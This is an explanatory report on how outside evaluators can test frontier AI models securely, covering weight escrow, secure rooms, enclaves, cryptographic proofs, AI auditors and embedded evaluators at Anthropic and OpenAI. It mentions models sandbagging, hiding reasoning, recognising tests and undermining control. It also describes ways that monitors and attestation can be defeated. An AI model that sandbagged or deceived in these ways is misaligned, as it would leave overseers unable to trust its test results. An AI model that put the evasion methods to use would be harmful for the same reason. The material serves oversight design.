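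In 2020, new commissioners voted 3–2 to abandon the whole regulation. The CFTC's *Regulation Automated Trading; Withdrawal* (2020) ruled out making firms hand over source code without a subpoena. One of the dissenters, Rostin Behnam, thought objections to a few parts didn't justify discarding the rest. The majority also disliked the plan's registration requirements and detailed technical rules, so firmer protection for source code might not have saved it. But the CFTC could easily have addressed Giancarlo's complaint about safeguards by moving a few sentences from its explanation into the rule. Likewise, an evaluator who promises to work only on an AI company's machines should put that promise in the contract.

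### What a deposit of AI weights would be good for

Suppose someone uses an AI model in an attack in March and the investigation starts in September. By then the company may have replaced the model twice. If an escrow agent had kept the March version, investigators could rerun the attacker's prompts on it.

A model's output is usually partly random, so one run might not reproduce the dangerous answer. If the model gives that answer in 2% of runs, 150 runs have about a 95% chance of producing it at least once.

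Investigators could also use the deposit to test old models with new methods. If researchers invent a better way to detect sandbagging next year, evaluators could use it to retest a model they cleared this year.

For either purpose, the deposit needs to include the weights and the other items that the company would hash, such as its safety filters and the software that runs the model. To reconstruct an incident, investigators also need the logs, as the traders told the CFTC. The company may not own all the software, which was Diebold's problem, so the contract should list anything missing from the deposit and explain how to get it.

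### The deposit as a target for thieves

If a company deposits ten versions a year of the trillion-parameter model used in earlier examples, and the escrow agent keeps each for five years, the agent would eventually hold 50 TB, which fits on three large hard drives. The agent would be an attractive target, like a laboratory that holds several companies' models, and an escrow service that costs $2,000 a year is unlikely to be ready for attacks by government hackers.

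Encryption reduces the danger, but someone has to hold the key. If the company holds it, the company can block an investigation, and if the agent holds it, a thief who breaks in gets both the key and the copy. A better method splits the key so that any two of three parties can recover it. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published the standard way to do this in 1979.

Take a key of 5 and choose a random slope, say 3, to make a straight line:

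y = 5 + 3x

The company gets the point (1, 8), the escrow agent gets (2, 11), and a court-appointed official gets (3, 14). Any two points determine the line, and the key is the line's value of y when x is 0. Infinitely many lines pass through a single point. Real systems use enormous numbers and remainder arithmetic, so one point reveals nothing about the key. The agent and the official could then open the deposit together without the company's consent, but neither could open it alone, nor could a thief who had robbed only one of them.

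An escrow agent that can't decrypt the model can't run Virginia's checks on it, so an evaluator would have to check the model at the company before it is encrypted. The evaluator would hash the weights and confirm that the model gives the expected answers to a fixed set of prompts. The evaluator would then watch the company encrypt the same files, and would record a hash of the encrypted copy.

The release terms also need to change, because software escrow releases the code to the customer, which would be reckless with model weights. The contract should allow their release only to a named secure facility for a specific investigation, and the supplier's bankruptcy shouldn't entitle any customer to a copy.

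In most cases, it is probably simpler and better for the company to promise to keep every released version for a fixed period, while the evaluator holds only the hashes. This creates no second copy outside the company. The evaluator can use the hashes to detect that the company has deleted or altered a version, but not to restore the original. A full deposit seems worth the risk mainly when the company might collapse or has a strong reason to destroy evidence.

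### What to read in a room, and what to run

A reading room works well for AI companies' documents and ordinary code. Evaluators could read training records and internal test reports there, and check whether the software that serves the model treats their accounts differently, for example by sending their questions to a safer model. To rely on the code they read, they would need to confirm that it matches the software running on the company's servers. The Huawei centre's experience suggests arranging repeatable builds before the review starts.

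A supervised room protects large amounts of material much better than it protects a good idea that fits on one page, because readers can remember something like a training method.

Evaluators cannot learn about a model by reading its weights. They have to run it, which takes specialised chips, not just a laptop.

Volkov and colleagues propose that evaluators run their tests from a secure room like those that intelligence agencies use, where visitors hand over their phones and the walls block sound and radio signals. A less strict version is a locked-down laptop with no USB port or printer connection, which serves only as a screen and keyboard for the company's computers. Volkov and colleagues don't know how much this would slow evaluators down, and mention possibilities from 20% to a factor of ten.

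Giving evaluators only a screen and keyboard limits how much they can steal. Someone copying data by hand at 50 words a minute gets about 144 kilobytes in an eight-hour day, so the 144 GB compressed copy of the model would take a million days. A hidden camera that photographs a screen of 5,000 characters every second would cut this to 1,000 days, and photographing data encoded as coloured dots would be faster still. The phone ban therefore matters, but so do limits on what the company's computers display. If evaluators can run tests without ever seeing the raw weights, they can steal much less with a camera.

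## Testing through a restricted interface or sealed hardware

Secure rooms rely on guards, phone bans and screens that show as little as possible. Because a model is software, an AI company can also use other software to control what comes out of it. The company can have evaluators work through a program that runs approved tests and returns only the results. It can run that program inside a processor that neither side can look into, or attach a mathematical proof to each of the model's answers.

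### One request through a restricted interface

Charnock and colleagues use the term "structured access" for interfaces that let evaluators apply white-box tools without touching the weights. Suppose an evaluator suspects that the trillion-parameter model from earlier examples is holding back on hacking challenges, and wants to run a deception probe on 2,000 transcripts of about 500 tokens each. The request might go like this:

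1. The evaluator uploads the transcripts, the probe and a short program. The program gives the hash of the model version to test, the layer to read and the results to return.
2. The owner's server compares the program with the contract's list of permitted operations. The list allows it to read activations but not to send them out, because someone could use them to work out weights.
3. The server runs the transcripts through the model. A small piece of code called a hook copies the activations at the chosen layer, about 33 GB in all, and the probe turns them into scores.
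4. A filter checks that the output is what the program promised, which is 2,000 rounded numbers taking up about 4 kilobytes. It deducts this from the team's total allowance for outgoing data.
5. The server returns the scores and records the request in a log that both sides keep.

If three transcripts score unusually high, the evaluator can ask for the score of every token in them to see which passages raised the scores. For a steering request, the server changes the activations itself and returns only the model's text. For a fine-tuning request, the server stores the altered model under a new name, lets the evaluator query it, and deletes it when the evaluation ends.

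Researchers already use similar interfaces on open models. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) describes vllm-lens, a tool from AISI that adds hooks to vLLM, a popular program for running language models. The National Deep Inference Fabric, based at Northeastern University, runs researchers' experiments on shared copies of open models and returns the values they ask for. Tinker, from Thinking Machines Lab, lets customers write their own fine-tuning procedures and runs them on its machines. These services don't have to hide the original weights, so an AI company that adopted one would need to add its own output filter.

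An interface on the company's servers protects the company's secrets much better than the evaluator's. The company can read the whole request, including any test questions the evaluator wanted to keep secret. Even an honest company might accidentally let those questions into its training data. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) calls this a "mutual privacy problem", in which each side needs information the other wants to keep private.

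### Running the test inside an enclave

Ordinary encryption can't solve this problem because it protects data only in storage or in transit. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* explains that running a model requires full access to its weights, inputs and outputs. A secure enclave decrypts them only inside an isolated area of the processor that the machine's operator can't read.

Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe how an owner and an evaluator can share one. In outline:

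1. **Loading.** One side starts the machine. As each layer of software loads, from the firmware to the evaluation program, the layer below it computes a hash.
2. **Attestation.** The processor signs the list of hashes, using a key derived from a secret that the manufacturer put in the chip. The report also includes a random number from whoever asked for it, so that nobody can pass off an old report as new.
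3. **Checking.** Each side compares the hashes with the ones it expects. It can work these out from public source code if the software has repeatable builds, which the Huawei centre struggled to get.
4. **Key release.** If everything matches, the owner sends the weights, or the key to an encrypted copy of them, through a channel that only this enclave can read. The evaluator sends the test questions in the same way.
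5. **Running and filtering.** The enclave runs the test and releases only the results that both sides agreed to. It then shuts down and destroys the key that protected its memory.

Large models run on AI chips, so the sealed hardware has to include them. Nvidia's H100 was the first AI chip with an enclave mode, according to Hazy Research's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025). The ordinary processor beside it also has to be an enclave, because it handles unencrypted text and weights before they reach the AI chip.

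### What each side still has to trust

Both sides have to trust the chip maker. Its keys authenticate every attestation report, and outsiders can't check the lowest layers of its software by rebuilding them. Trask and colleagues argue that the cloud provider and the chip maker would have to collude to breach the sealed hardware.

Published attacks suggest that this is too optimistic, because whoever runs the machine can sometimes defeat its protections alone. Foreshadow, an attack published in 2018, exploited a flaw in Intel processors to extract the keys that sign attestation reports, without opening the machine. Intel issued fixes. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published TEE.fail, an attack on newer Intel and AMD enclaves. They used equipment costing under $1,000 to read traffic between the processor and its memory chips, and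 recovered signing keys. They also showed that a forged report could undermine the attestation of Nvidia's AI chips. Intel and AMD don't promise to stop attackers who can physically tamper with the machine.

The weights are safer if the machine is in the owner's building, because a successful attack on a machine in the evaluator's building could expose them. An attack in the owner's building could still expose the test questions or produce a false report of which model ran, but it wouldn't put the weights at any more risk than before. An independent data centre might suit an evaluator who doesn't trust the owner.

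Both sides also have to trust the software inside the enclave. Attestation proves which output filter ran, but not that the filter works. A slow cable provides a backup that doesn't depend on software. As MIRI's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* points out, a cable's bandwidth limits how much data anyone can send through it. A serial link at 9,600 bits per second carries at most about 104 MB a day, almost exactly the daily limit suggested earlier for an evaluation team.

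### Three trials

Anthropic, AISI and OpenMined, a nonprofit that makes privacy software, ran the first trial in 2024. They tested GPT-2, a small public model from 2019, on five rows of a public biology dataset. *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, published by OpenMined, acknowledges that neither side had anything confidential at stake. The trial mostly tested whether two organisations could coordinate the process, and Charnock and colleagues noted the practical burden of needing everyone online at the same time.

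In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced a trial in which both it and the evaluators had real secrets to protect (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*). AVERI, a research institute that works on AI auditing, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with unpublished questions on subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI safety institute then tested the model with its own private questions about harmful content. The model ran on a single H100 GPU in Google's cloud. The evaluators couldn't see the weights, and the system was designed to keep the questions and answers from Google.

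However, Google owned the model and ran the cloud, and its services signed and checked the attestation reports, so the evaluators relied on Google for part of their protection against it. Some of the software that ran the model was also proprietary, so AVERI couldn't inspect all of it, and outsiders couldn't rebuild the operating system. AVERI knew about the proprietary code and accepted the arrangement. Trask and colleagues, most of whom work for Google or OpenMined, report these gaps and plan to address them. A rerun on another company's cloud would be more convincing.

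Also in 2026, Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, ran white-box tools in an enclave. Its design lets an evaluator capture activations, steer the model and compute gradients with respect to the input, while filters control what leaves the enclave. Pour Demain worked with Tinfoil, which sells enclave hosting, to run vllm-lens on GLM-5.1, an open model with about 744 billion parameters, using eight Nvidia H200 chips. The trillion-parameter model in the earlier examples would need about the same hardware.

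| Trial | Model | What the evaluators could do | What was missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenMined, Anthropic and AISI, 2024 | GPT-2 | Run a tiny public test | Secrets on either side |
| Google DeepMind, AVERI and Singapore, 2026 | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Send private questions and read the answers | Access to the model's internals |
| Pour Demain and Tinfoil, 2026 | GLM-5.1 | Capture activations | Secret weights |

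None of the three ran white-box tests on a closed model. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, which proposes an architecture very similar to Pour Demain's, judges the enclave hardware ready for use but says that the layer that gives evaluators their measurements still has to be built and tested. Hardware may not be the main delay, since Trask and colleagues found that legal agreements and code review took more effort than the computing.

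### How much slower an enclave is

Trask and colleagues cite an Nvidia figure of less than 5% for the slowdown. Pour Demain's trial found a slowdown of 6.7% when GLM-5.1 ran normally and 33.4% when evaluators attached vllm-lens.

McCann-Sayles and Verma, who work for Tinfoil, trace most of the difference to how vllm-lens works. To generate a token, the ordinary processor sends the AI chip hundreds of small instructions. vLLM normally records the sequence once and replays it with a single instruction. Hooks don't run during a replay, so vllm-lens switches the recording off. Each instruction then has to cross the encrypted link between the two chips separately.

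They also published timings that seem to come from a different model:

| How the model ran | Without an enclave | With an enclave | Added by the enclave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded instructions | 0.445 s | 0.494 s | 11% |
| Separate instructions, no hooks | 1.589 s | 2.114 s | 33% |
| Separate instructions, with vllm-lens | 1.567 s | 2.168 s | 38% |

The percentages understate how long an evaluator would wait. The test takes 0.445 seconds when the model runs ordinarily and 2.168 seconds with hooks inside an enclave, almost five times as long. Most of the slowdown comes from the tool, which alone makes the model about 3.5 times slower. McCann-Sayles and Verma think a redesigned tool could slow down only the layers it reads. Tinfoil has an interest in making enclaves look fast, but it published the unflattering figures too, and anyone with the same chips can repeat the test.

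A slowdown of this size seems acceptable for a few thousand transcripts. It could be a real problem for training a sparse autoencoder.

### Proving which model gave an answer

According to *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), enclave attestation also ties the parties to particular chips and doesn't extend to Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium, which some AI companies use. A cryptographic proof avoids this dependence because anyone can check it with mathematics alone.

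The provider first publishes a commitment, which fixes the model's weights without revealing them, much as a hash does. It then attaches a proof to an answer, showing that the committed weights produced it. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) proposed using such proofs to publish test results that outsiders could verify without seeing the model.

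Checking a calculation can take much less work than repeating it. The toy unit from earlier, with weights of 0.5 and −2, turned inputs of 6 and 1 into 1, and inputs of 2 and 1 into −1. A checker can test both runs at once by picking random multipliers, say 3 and 5, and combining the runs:

combined inputs: 3 × (6, 1) + 5 × (2, 1) = (28, 8)
correct output: 0.5 × 28 + (−2) × 8 = −2
combined claimed outputs: 3 × 1 + 5 × (−1) = −2

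The last two lines agree, so the claim passes. If the provider had falsely reported 0 for the second run, the last line would have been 3. The checker can combine thousands of runs in this way and use the weights only once. A provider that reports false results will almost certainly fail the check if it can't predict the multipliers.

The checker in this example has to know the weights. A zero-knowledge proof applies related random checks to disguised numbers, so the checker learns only whether the claim is true.

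In November 2026, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, a prototype of this kind. Its makers tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta with 400 billion parameters, of which it uses about 17 billion for each token. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, gives the costs:

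| Step | Cost |
|---|---|
| Commit to the weights | 39 minutes, once per model |
| Produce proofs | About 110 tokens a second on one H100 |
| Store the proof for a 1,024-token request | 18.78 MB |
| Check that proof | About 17 seconds on an ordinary processor |
| Overall | 72 to 94 times the chip time of running the model normally |

At that speed, a 1,024-token request takes about nine seconds to prove. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* that the only earlier proof for the same model took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens.

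The prototype's makers proved the protocol's main security properties in Lean, a proof assistant, but they don't guarantee that the paper, the Lean version and the working code all match. Song's more basic objection is that FlashProve proves the output of a version of the model that uses whole numbers, while companies serve models that use rounded decimals. Their outputs can differ on long texts or when two tokens are almost equally likely, and then an honest company can't produce a proof.

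Song's alternative checks random samples of the calculations that the company ran. At the default settings, a company could skip or replace just under half the work and still pass. Lowering that share to 10% makes the proofs take about 6.6 times as much computation. Song designed the method to catch providers that save money by swapping in a cheaper model. It would be a weak defence against a company that wanted to hide a few dangerous answers.

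### Matching the tested model to the public one

An evaluator could use proofs to check whether the company releases the model it submitted for testing:

1. Before the evaluation, the company publishes a commitment to the weights.
2. The evaluator asks for proofs of a random sample of the test answers.
3. After release, the evaluator uses the public service through ordinary accounts, and only later chooses which answers the company must prove.
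4. The evaluator checks these proofs against the original commitment and reports any that fail or never arrive.

The company has to answer before it knows which answers the evaluator will pick, so it can't use the approved model only for the ones that will be checked. If it secretly uses another model for 1% of answers, checking 300 at random gives the evaluator about a 95% chance of finding at least one. At FlashProve's speed on Maverick, checking 300 proofs would take about an hour and a half.

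Random sampling also makes the cost manageable. If the company proves one answer in 10,000, even a 94-fold overhead adds less than 1% to its computing bill.

Proofs fit less well with a cap on outgoing data during the evaluation itself. Each is almost 19 MB, so six would exceed a limit of 100 MB a day. The evaluator could check them on a separate machine inside the owner's network and take out only the results.

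A proof about weights also doesn't cover safety filters. Enclaves can cover both, and they cost far less to run. Tinfoil (2026) already offers a service that ties a public commitment to the server running the model, and customers can check that link on every request. For now, attestation seems the better everyday check, with occasional proofs for companies whose chips lack enclaves or whose evaluators don't trust the hardware.

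Hardware could also document training. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) suggests using it to prove that a company ran a fixed set of tests at regular intervals while it trained a model. This would support the checkpoint comparisons that Apollo Research wants, although it wouldn't let an evaluator investigate an odd result.

### Following up a surprise

That limitation applies to any system that runs only pre-approved tests. An evaluator often doesn't know what to test next until an earlier result looks strange. In the sandbagging contest, probes gave high scores to a model that wasn't sandbagging because it used double negatives. If the evaluator had received only one average score per test, they would not have seen the cause and might have accused an innocent developer.

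One reply is that a wide menu of general operations would allow most unforeseen experiments. If evaluators can read any layer, fit any linear probe, steer in any direction and fine-tune on any examples, they can combine these operations in ways that nobody planned. All six kinds of test described earlier can be done with such operations. The menu would not cover an entirely new method, such as a tool that needs a different kind of access to the model's calculation.

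An evaluator needs fast approval to use new methods. If an investigation requires ten new programs and the company takes two working days to approve each, waiting uses up all 20 days that Charnock and colleagues recommend as a minimum. With two-hour approvals, waiting takes less than three days.

The company could also approve individual functions instead of whole programs. Trask and colleagues suggest letting each side hide parts of its code, as long as the enclave confirms that the hidden parts call only approved functions. A function that adds two lists of numbers would be approved, but one that opens a network connection wouldn't. An evaluator could then write a new test in an afternoon without showing it to the company. The Gemini trial couldn't fully apply this method because of Google's proprietary functions, so the method still needs a proper test.

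This approach shifts most of the control from what the evaluator runs to what data leaves, which seems right because the weights are at risk only if data leaves. An evaluator's program could still hide weights in results that look harmless, so the cap on total output still has to apply. The filter could also block the detail that would explain a strange result, in which case someone with permission to look at the raw activations on the owner's premises has to investigate.

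### An AI auditor that reports only a verdict

Some questions concern a company's private records more than its model. An evaluator might want to know whether a company trains its model on the model's chain of thought, since that could teach the model to hide its reasoning. The company may not want a person to check by reading its training records.

Rinberg's *Auditor in a box* proposes having an AI model inside an enclave examine a company's records. The company and the evaluator first write and sign a plan that specifies the data, the instructions to the AI and the permitted output. The company then sends the records to the enclave, the AI reads them, and a simple program releases only "yes" or "no", which is one bit of information regardless of what the AI read. A weekly verdict would release 52 bits a year, while the weights of a trillion-parameter model, stored at 8 bits each, contain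 8 trillion.

Rinberg has released a working prototype. In a related experiment, *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) ran open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters in an H100 enclave to answer questions about private data from two parties. The tasks involved short documents and were much easier than auditing an AI company.

If the auditor wrongly reports a violation, the company can appeal by giving the auditor more evidence inside the enclave. A public log records failed appeals, so a company can't quietly keep trying until one succeeds. Nobody has a similar reason to appeal when the auditor misses a violation, because the result favors the company and the evaluator can't tell that it is wrong.

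AI auditors still miss many problems. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), Anthropic's investigator agent found a test model's hidden goal in 42% of attempts. Newer models would probably do better, but before relying on an AI auditor's verdicts, an evaluator should plant known violations in test records and measure how many it catches.

The company could also try to trick the auditor. Rinberg wants to use an open model so that both sides can examine it, but the company could then practise on an identical copy until it finds text that reliably produces a "no". A closed model would be harder to practise against, but the company might fear that its verdicts would contain secret signals. A reader commenting on the proposal suggested using five models from auditors in five countries and releasing only the majority's answer.

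Even an honest and accurate auditor can judge only the records it receives. A company could send it clean records and train another model elsewhere. Rinberg therefore wants a human evaluator with access to the company's systems to decide which questions are worth asking, connect the auditor to the right data, and return regularly to check that it is still connected.

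## Placing outside evaluators inside AI companies

An AI auditor that returns only a verdict still needs someone on site who knows which questions to ask and where the company keeps its records. In late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to admit embedded evaluators, who work inside the AI company, use its equipment and have some of the access its staff have.

These agreements give outsiders far more information than they had before, but most of it comes from documents, transcripts and conversations. Only one agreement clearly covers a model's internals.

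### Why companies let evaluators in

Outside evaluators used to get a model after training, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) lists several problems with this. A model can do serious damage inside the company long before the public gets it. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every place where staff use the model. A finished model may also recognise that it is being tested.

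METR, a nonprofit that studies the most advanced AI agents, had already done more than test finished models. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, participating companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chain of thought, and told it how they used and monitored AI. The companies also decided which non-public information METR could publish. METR's *Updates* lists two shorter exercises from 2026, in which its staff spent three weeks testing the internal monitoring systems of Anthropic and then OpenAI.

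In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give a team of outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access, including to how the company trains its models. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes him comparing the idea to supervisors who work inside banks. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same on September 12, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence also promised to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators.

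### METR at Anthropic

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026) explains that the company can't publish all its safety information because some of it would help criminals or competitors. Anthropic therefore wants evaluators to see the information and publish their reasoning about the risks, and it began with METR.

Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment and workspace (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*). They can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk-assessment team (春夏冬, 2026, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*). Anthropic can't veto METR's reports (Boero, 2026, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*), but it can require METR to remove sensitive information.

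Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and with the consulting firm Accenture. It is in early talks with Hugging Face, which hosts open AI models. These evaluators get less access than METR and have more limited rights to publish.

Using company equipment has a security advantage, because less of the company's information ends up on the evaluator's systems. METR, an outside evaluator, has had trouble securing its own. METR (2026) disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key in March, which let them use public AI models at METR's expense. In May, attackers probed its public systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection that METR had left open by mistake. METR believes the attackers got nothing sensitive in either case, but it called both incidents near-misses and spent more on security.

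Equipment can't control what people say to each other. METR said in February that it sorts its information into six levels of confidentiality (METR, 2026). At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename.

### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI followed on November 16. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four evaluators and gave each a different job.

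According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), the organisation will send six people to OpenAI for four months to investigate whether OpenAI's models try to undermine the company's control over them. They will examine whether training encourages such behaviour, whether tests can bring it out, whether it has happened during internal use, and whether OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.

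METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run to date, including problems that the company's own tests missed. METR can set its own priorities within the access the two organisations have agreed on. They have also agreed in outline on a separate assessment of OpenAI's monitoring.

Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, will check the quality of OpenAI's tests for deception and similar behaviour. Goodfire, a company that develops tools for understanding what happens inside AI models, will analyse the internals of OpenAI's models.

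Transluce published its conditions in unusual detail in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*:

- **Time:** The pilot lasts six weeks, starting in early December. Both sides intend to follow it with a fuller assessment in early 2027.
- **Access:** Transluce can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and read their raw chain of thought. It can also review selected tests, many transcripts from earlier runs, and documents in which OpenAI argues that its models are safe.
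- **More access:** Transluce can ask for more, but OpenAI decides. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI declined, and how that affected its conclusions.
- **Payment:** Transluce and its staff take no payment. OpenAI covers the cost of computing and provides devices and a temporary workspace.
- **Staff:** OpenAI must approve each person and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest.
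- **Disputes:** Transluce can take a disagreement to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.
- **Publication:** Transluce controls its report, but OpenAI sees it first and can ask for the removal of intellectual property and other non-public information.

Transluce also can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This is a serious restriction, because internal use is one of the main reasons for putting evaluators inside the company. If an internal model deceives its users and the released models don't, the public report will cover only the released models, so users and governments won't learn about the problem from Transluce. Somebody outside management will still know, because the committee will get the full findings.

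Apollo Research's terms with OpenAI seem better in one respect. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but can't request removals merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how any removals affect its conclusions, and will list the questions it couldn't answer.

Mowshowitz welcomed OpenAI's choice of evaluators and noted that the company had acted voluntarily, but argued that the arrangement falls short of Altman's pledge. Transluce agrees in its own case, saying that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

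### What employees may tell an evaluator

Under its agreement with OpenAI, Apollo Research can't publish information it learned from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If an engineer mentioned that a monitoring system was switched off for a week, Apollo would need to find the gap in the logs or get OpenAI to confirm it before publishing. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

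This rule protects OpenAI from rumours and from employees who are wrong. It also means an evaluator should ask for access to logs before starting interviews, because the interviews will often mainly show where to look.

OpenAI has dismissed researchers over allegations that they shared information with METR. The dismissals don't establish whether the allegations were true or whether sharing the information would have been justified. But employees who know about them may well say less to an evaluator, even one the company invited. An agreement could reduce this problem by stating which subjects staff may discuss and promising not to punish them for doing so. Without these terms, employees have to guess what the company would treat as a leak.

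Mowshowitz also reported that former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions of the November agreements unacceptable.

### Who can work on the inside of a model

The published terms rarely make clear whether an evaluator can run white-box tests:

| Evaluator | Outputs, records and staff | Activations or weights |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Internal tools, data and interviews, with limits on unreleased models | Unclear |
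| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, test results, monitoring systems and researchers | Unclear, though OpenAI will supply "tools and compute" for independent testing |
| METR at OpenAI | Answers from checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from one training run | Unclear, though METR may run experiments to bring out hidden behaviour |
| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models with raw chain of thought, selected tests, transcripts and safety documents | Not mentioned in the terms |
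| Goodfire at OpenAI | Whatever it needs to monitor and debug training | Yes, model internals |

METR's experiments on OpenAI's checkpoints could include fine-tuning or consist entirely of prompts. The difference would matter a great deal, given how well fine-tuning did in the sandbagging contest. An evaluator who wants to fine-tune should make sure the agreement explicitly mentions it.

Goodfire's work is the exception. OpenAI says the work is meant to help monitor, debug and align training runs, and that Goodfire will use its own platform to analyse model internals. In practice this must involve activations, and it may also involve steering or gradients. For example, Goodfire's researchers might find that a feature linked to flattering the user grows stronger during training, and then look for the training examples that strengthen it.

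Charnock and colleagues had found no such pilot on a closed model by January 2026, so Goodfire may be the first outside organisation to do this kind of work on a leading company's models under a publicly announced agreement. If Goodfire's staff can safely read activations on OpenAI's premises, the risk to the weights is a weaker argument against giving independent evaluators such as Apollo Research or METR the same access.

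However, Goodfire says its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to improve the models, though it will publish some as the work progresses. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also relays a report by *The Information* that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. That refusal may mean Goodfire cares about its independence, but a company that helps fix a model is still in an awkward position to certify that the model is safe.

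Less is public about the access that government institutes get. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, OpenAI said it had worked with the American and British institutes as well as METR and Apollo Research. It said it had given outside assessors early checkpoints of o3 and the versions it was considering for release. Comparing those versions doesn't require access to activations, and the finding by Charnock and colleagues suggests that these tests were not white-box. Singapore's institute got only questions and answers in its enclave trial with Google.

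Government institutes could in principle ask for more than a nonprofit can, but much of their access has also depended on the companies' cooperation. Britain's AISI does its own evaluations and now also funds and partners with METR, a private evaluator.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best test of an embedded arrangement so far is METR's investigation of whether AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic's safety policy treats a dramatic acceleration as an early warning, because safeguards could fall behind if AI systems help build their successors faster and faster.

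METR's staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They put in the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. At 40 hours a week, that comes to:

2.5 people × 11 weeks × 40 hours = 1,100 hours

This is more than four times what the blue team had in the sandbagging contest. METR took no payment from Anthropic, but it used Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse data.

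The team interviewed about 15 employees. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list of the data it saw, which includes measurements from different stages of training, the computing power used for each, benchmark scores for internal models, and forecasts of a future model's results. METR also looked at staffing data and employee surveys, but it didn't have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026).

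Casper and colleagues call all of this outside-the-box access. METR wanted to know how fast Anthropic's models were improving and why, so it could answer its question without examining the models' activations.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate relies heavily on an index that combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. If a company's score used to rise by 10 points a year and now rises by 19, progress is 1.9 times as fast. METR's results depended quite a lot on how it did the analysis:

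| Estimate | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 wouldn't surprise it |
| Main analysis of the index | 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Other reasonable ways to analyse the index | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Analysis that includes other companies' models | 1.4 times |

METR offered two explanations for the lower figure in the last row. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its progress, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

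METR also guessed, with a lot of uncertainty, that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. On a simple reading, if the speed of progress went from 1 to 2, AI added about 0.8, and Anthropic would have reached 1.2 without it. METR was more confident that faster growth in computing power doesn't explain the acceleration.

Inside access improved this estimate. The scores of unreleased models make it hard to believe that progress jumped once and then went back to its old pace. Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at released models could argue that it had.

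It also let METR compare Anthropic's public and private statements. In August, Anthropic stated in its public Risk Report that AI was speeding up its research considerably, but not yet by a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate there was just under 2. It thought this estimate more likely too high than too low, but considered a figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators, and suggested that "roughly 2" would have been more informative than "less than 2".

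In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Readers of the public report could not tell how close the company's own estimate was to that threshold.

### The evidence Anthropic removed

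Readers can't check most of METR's case. METR states at the start of its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. For example, it found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further, but Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic removed the analysis of possible bottlenecks.

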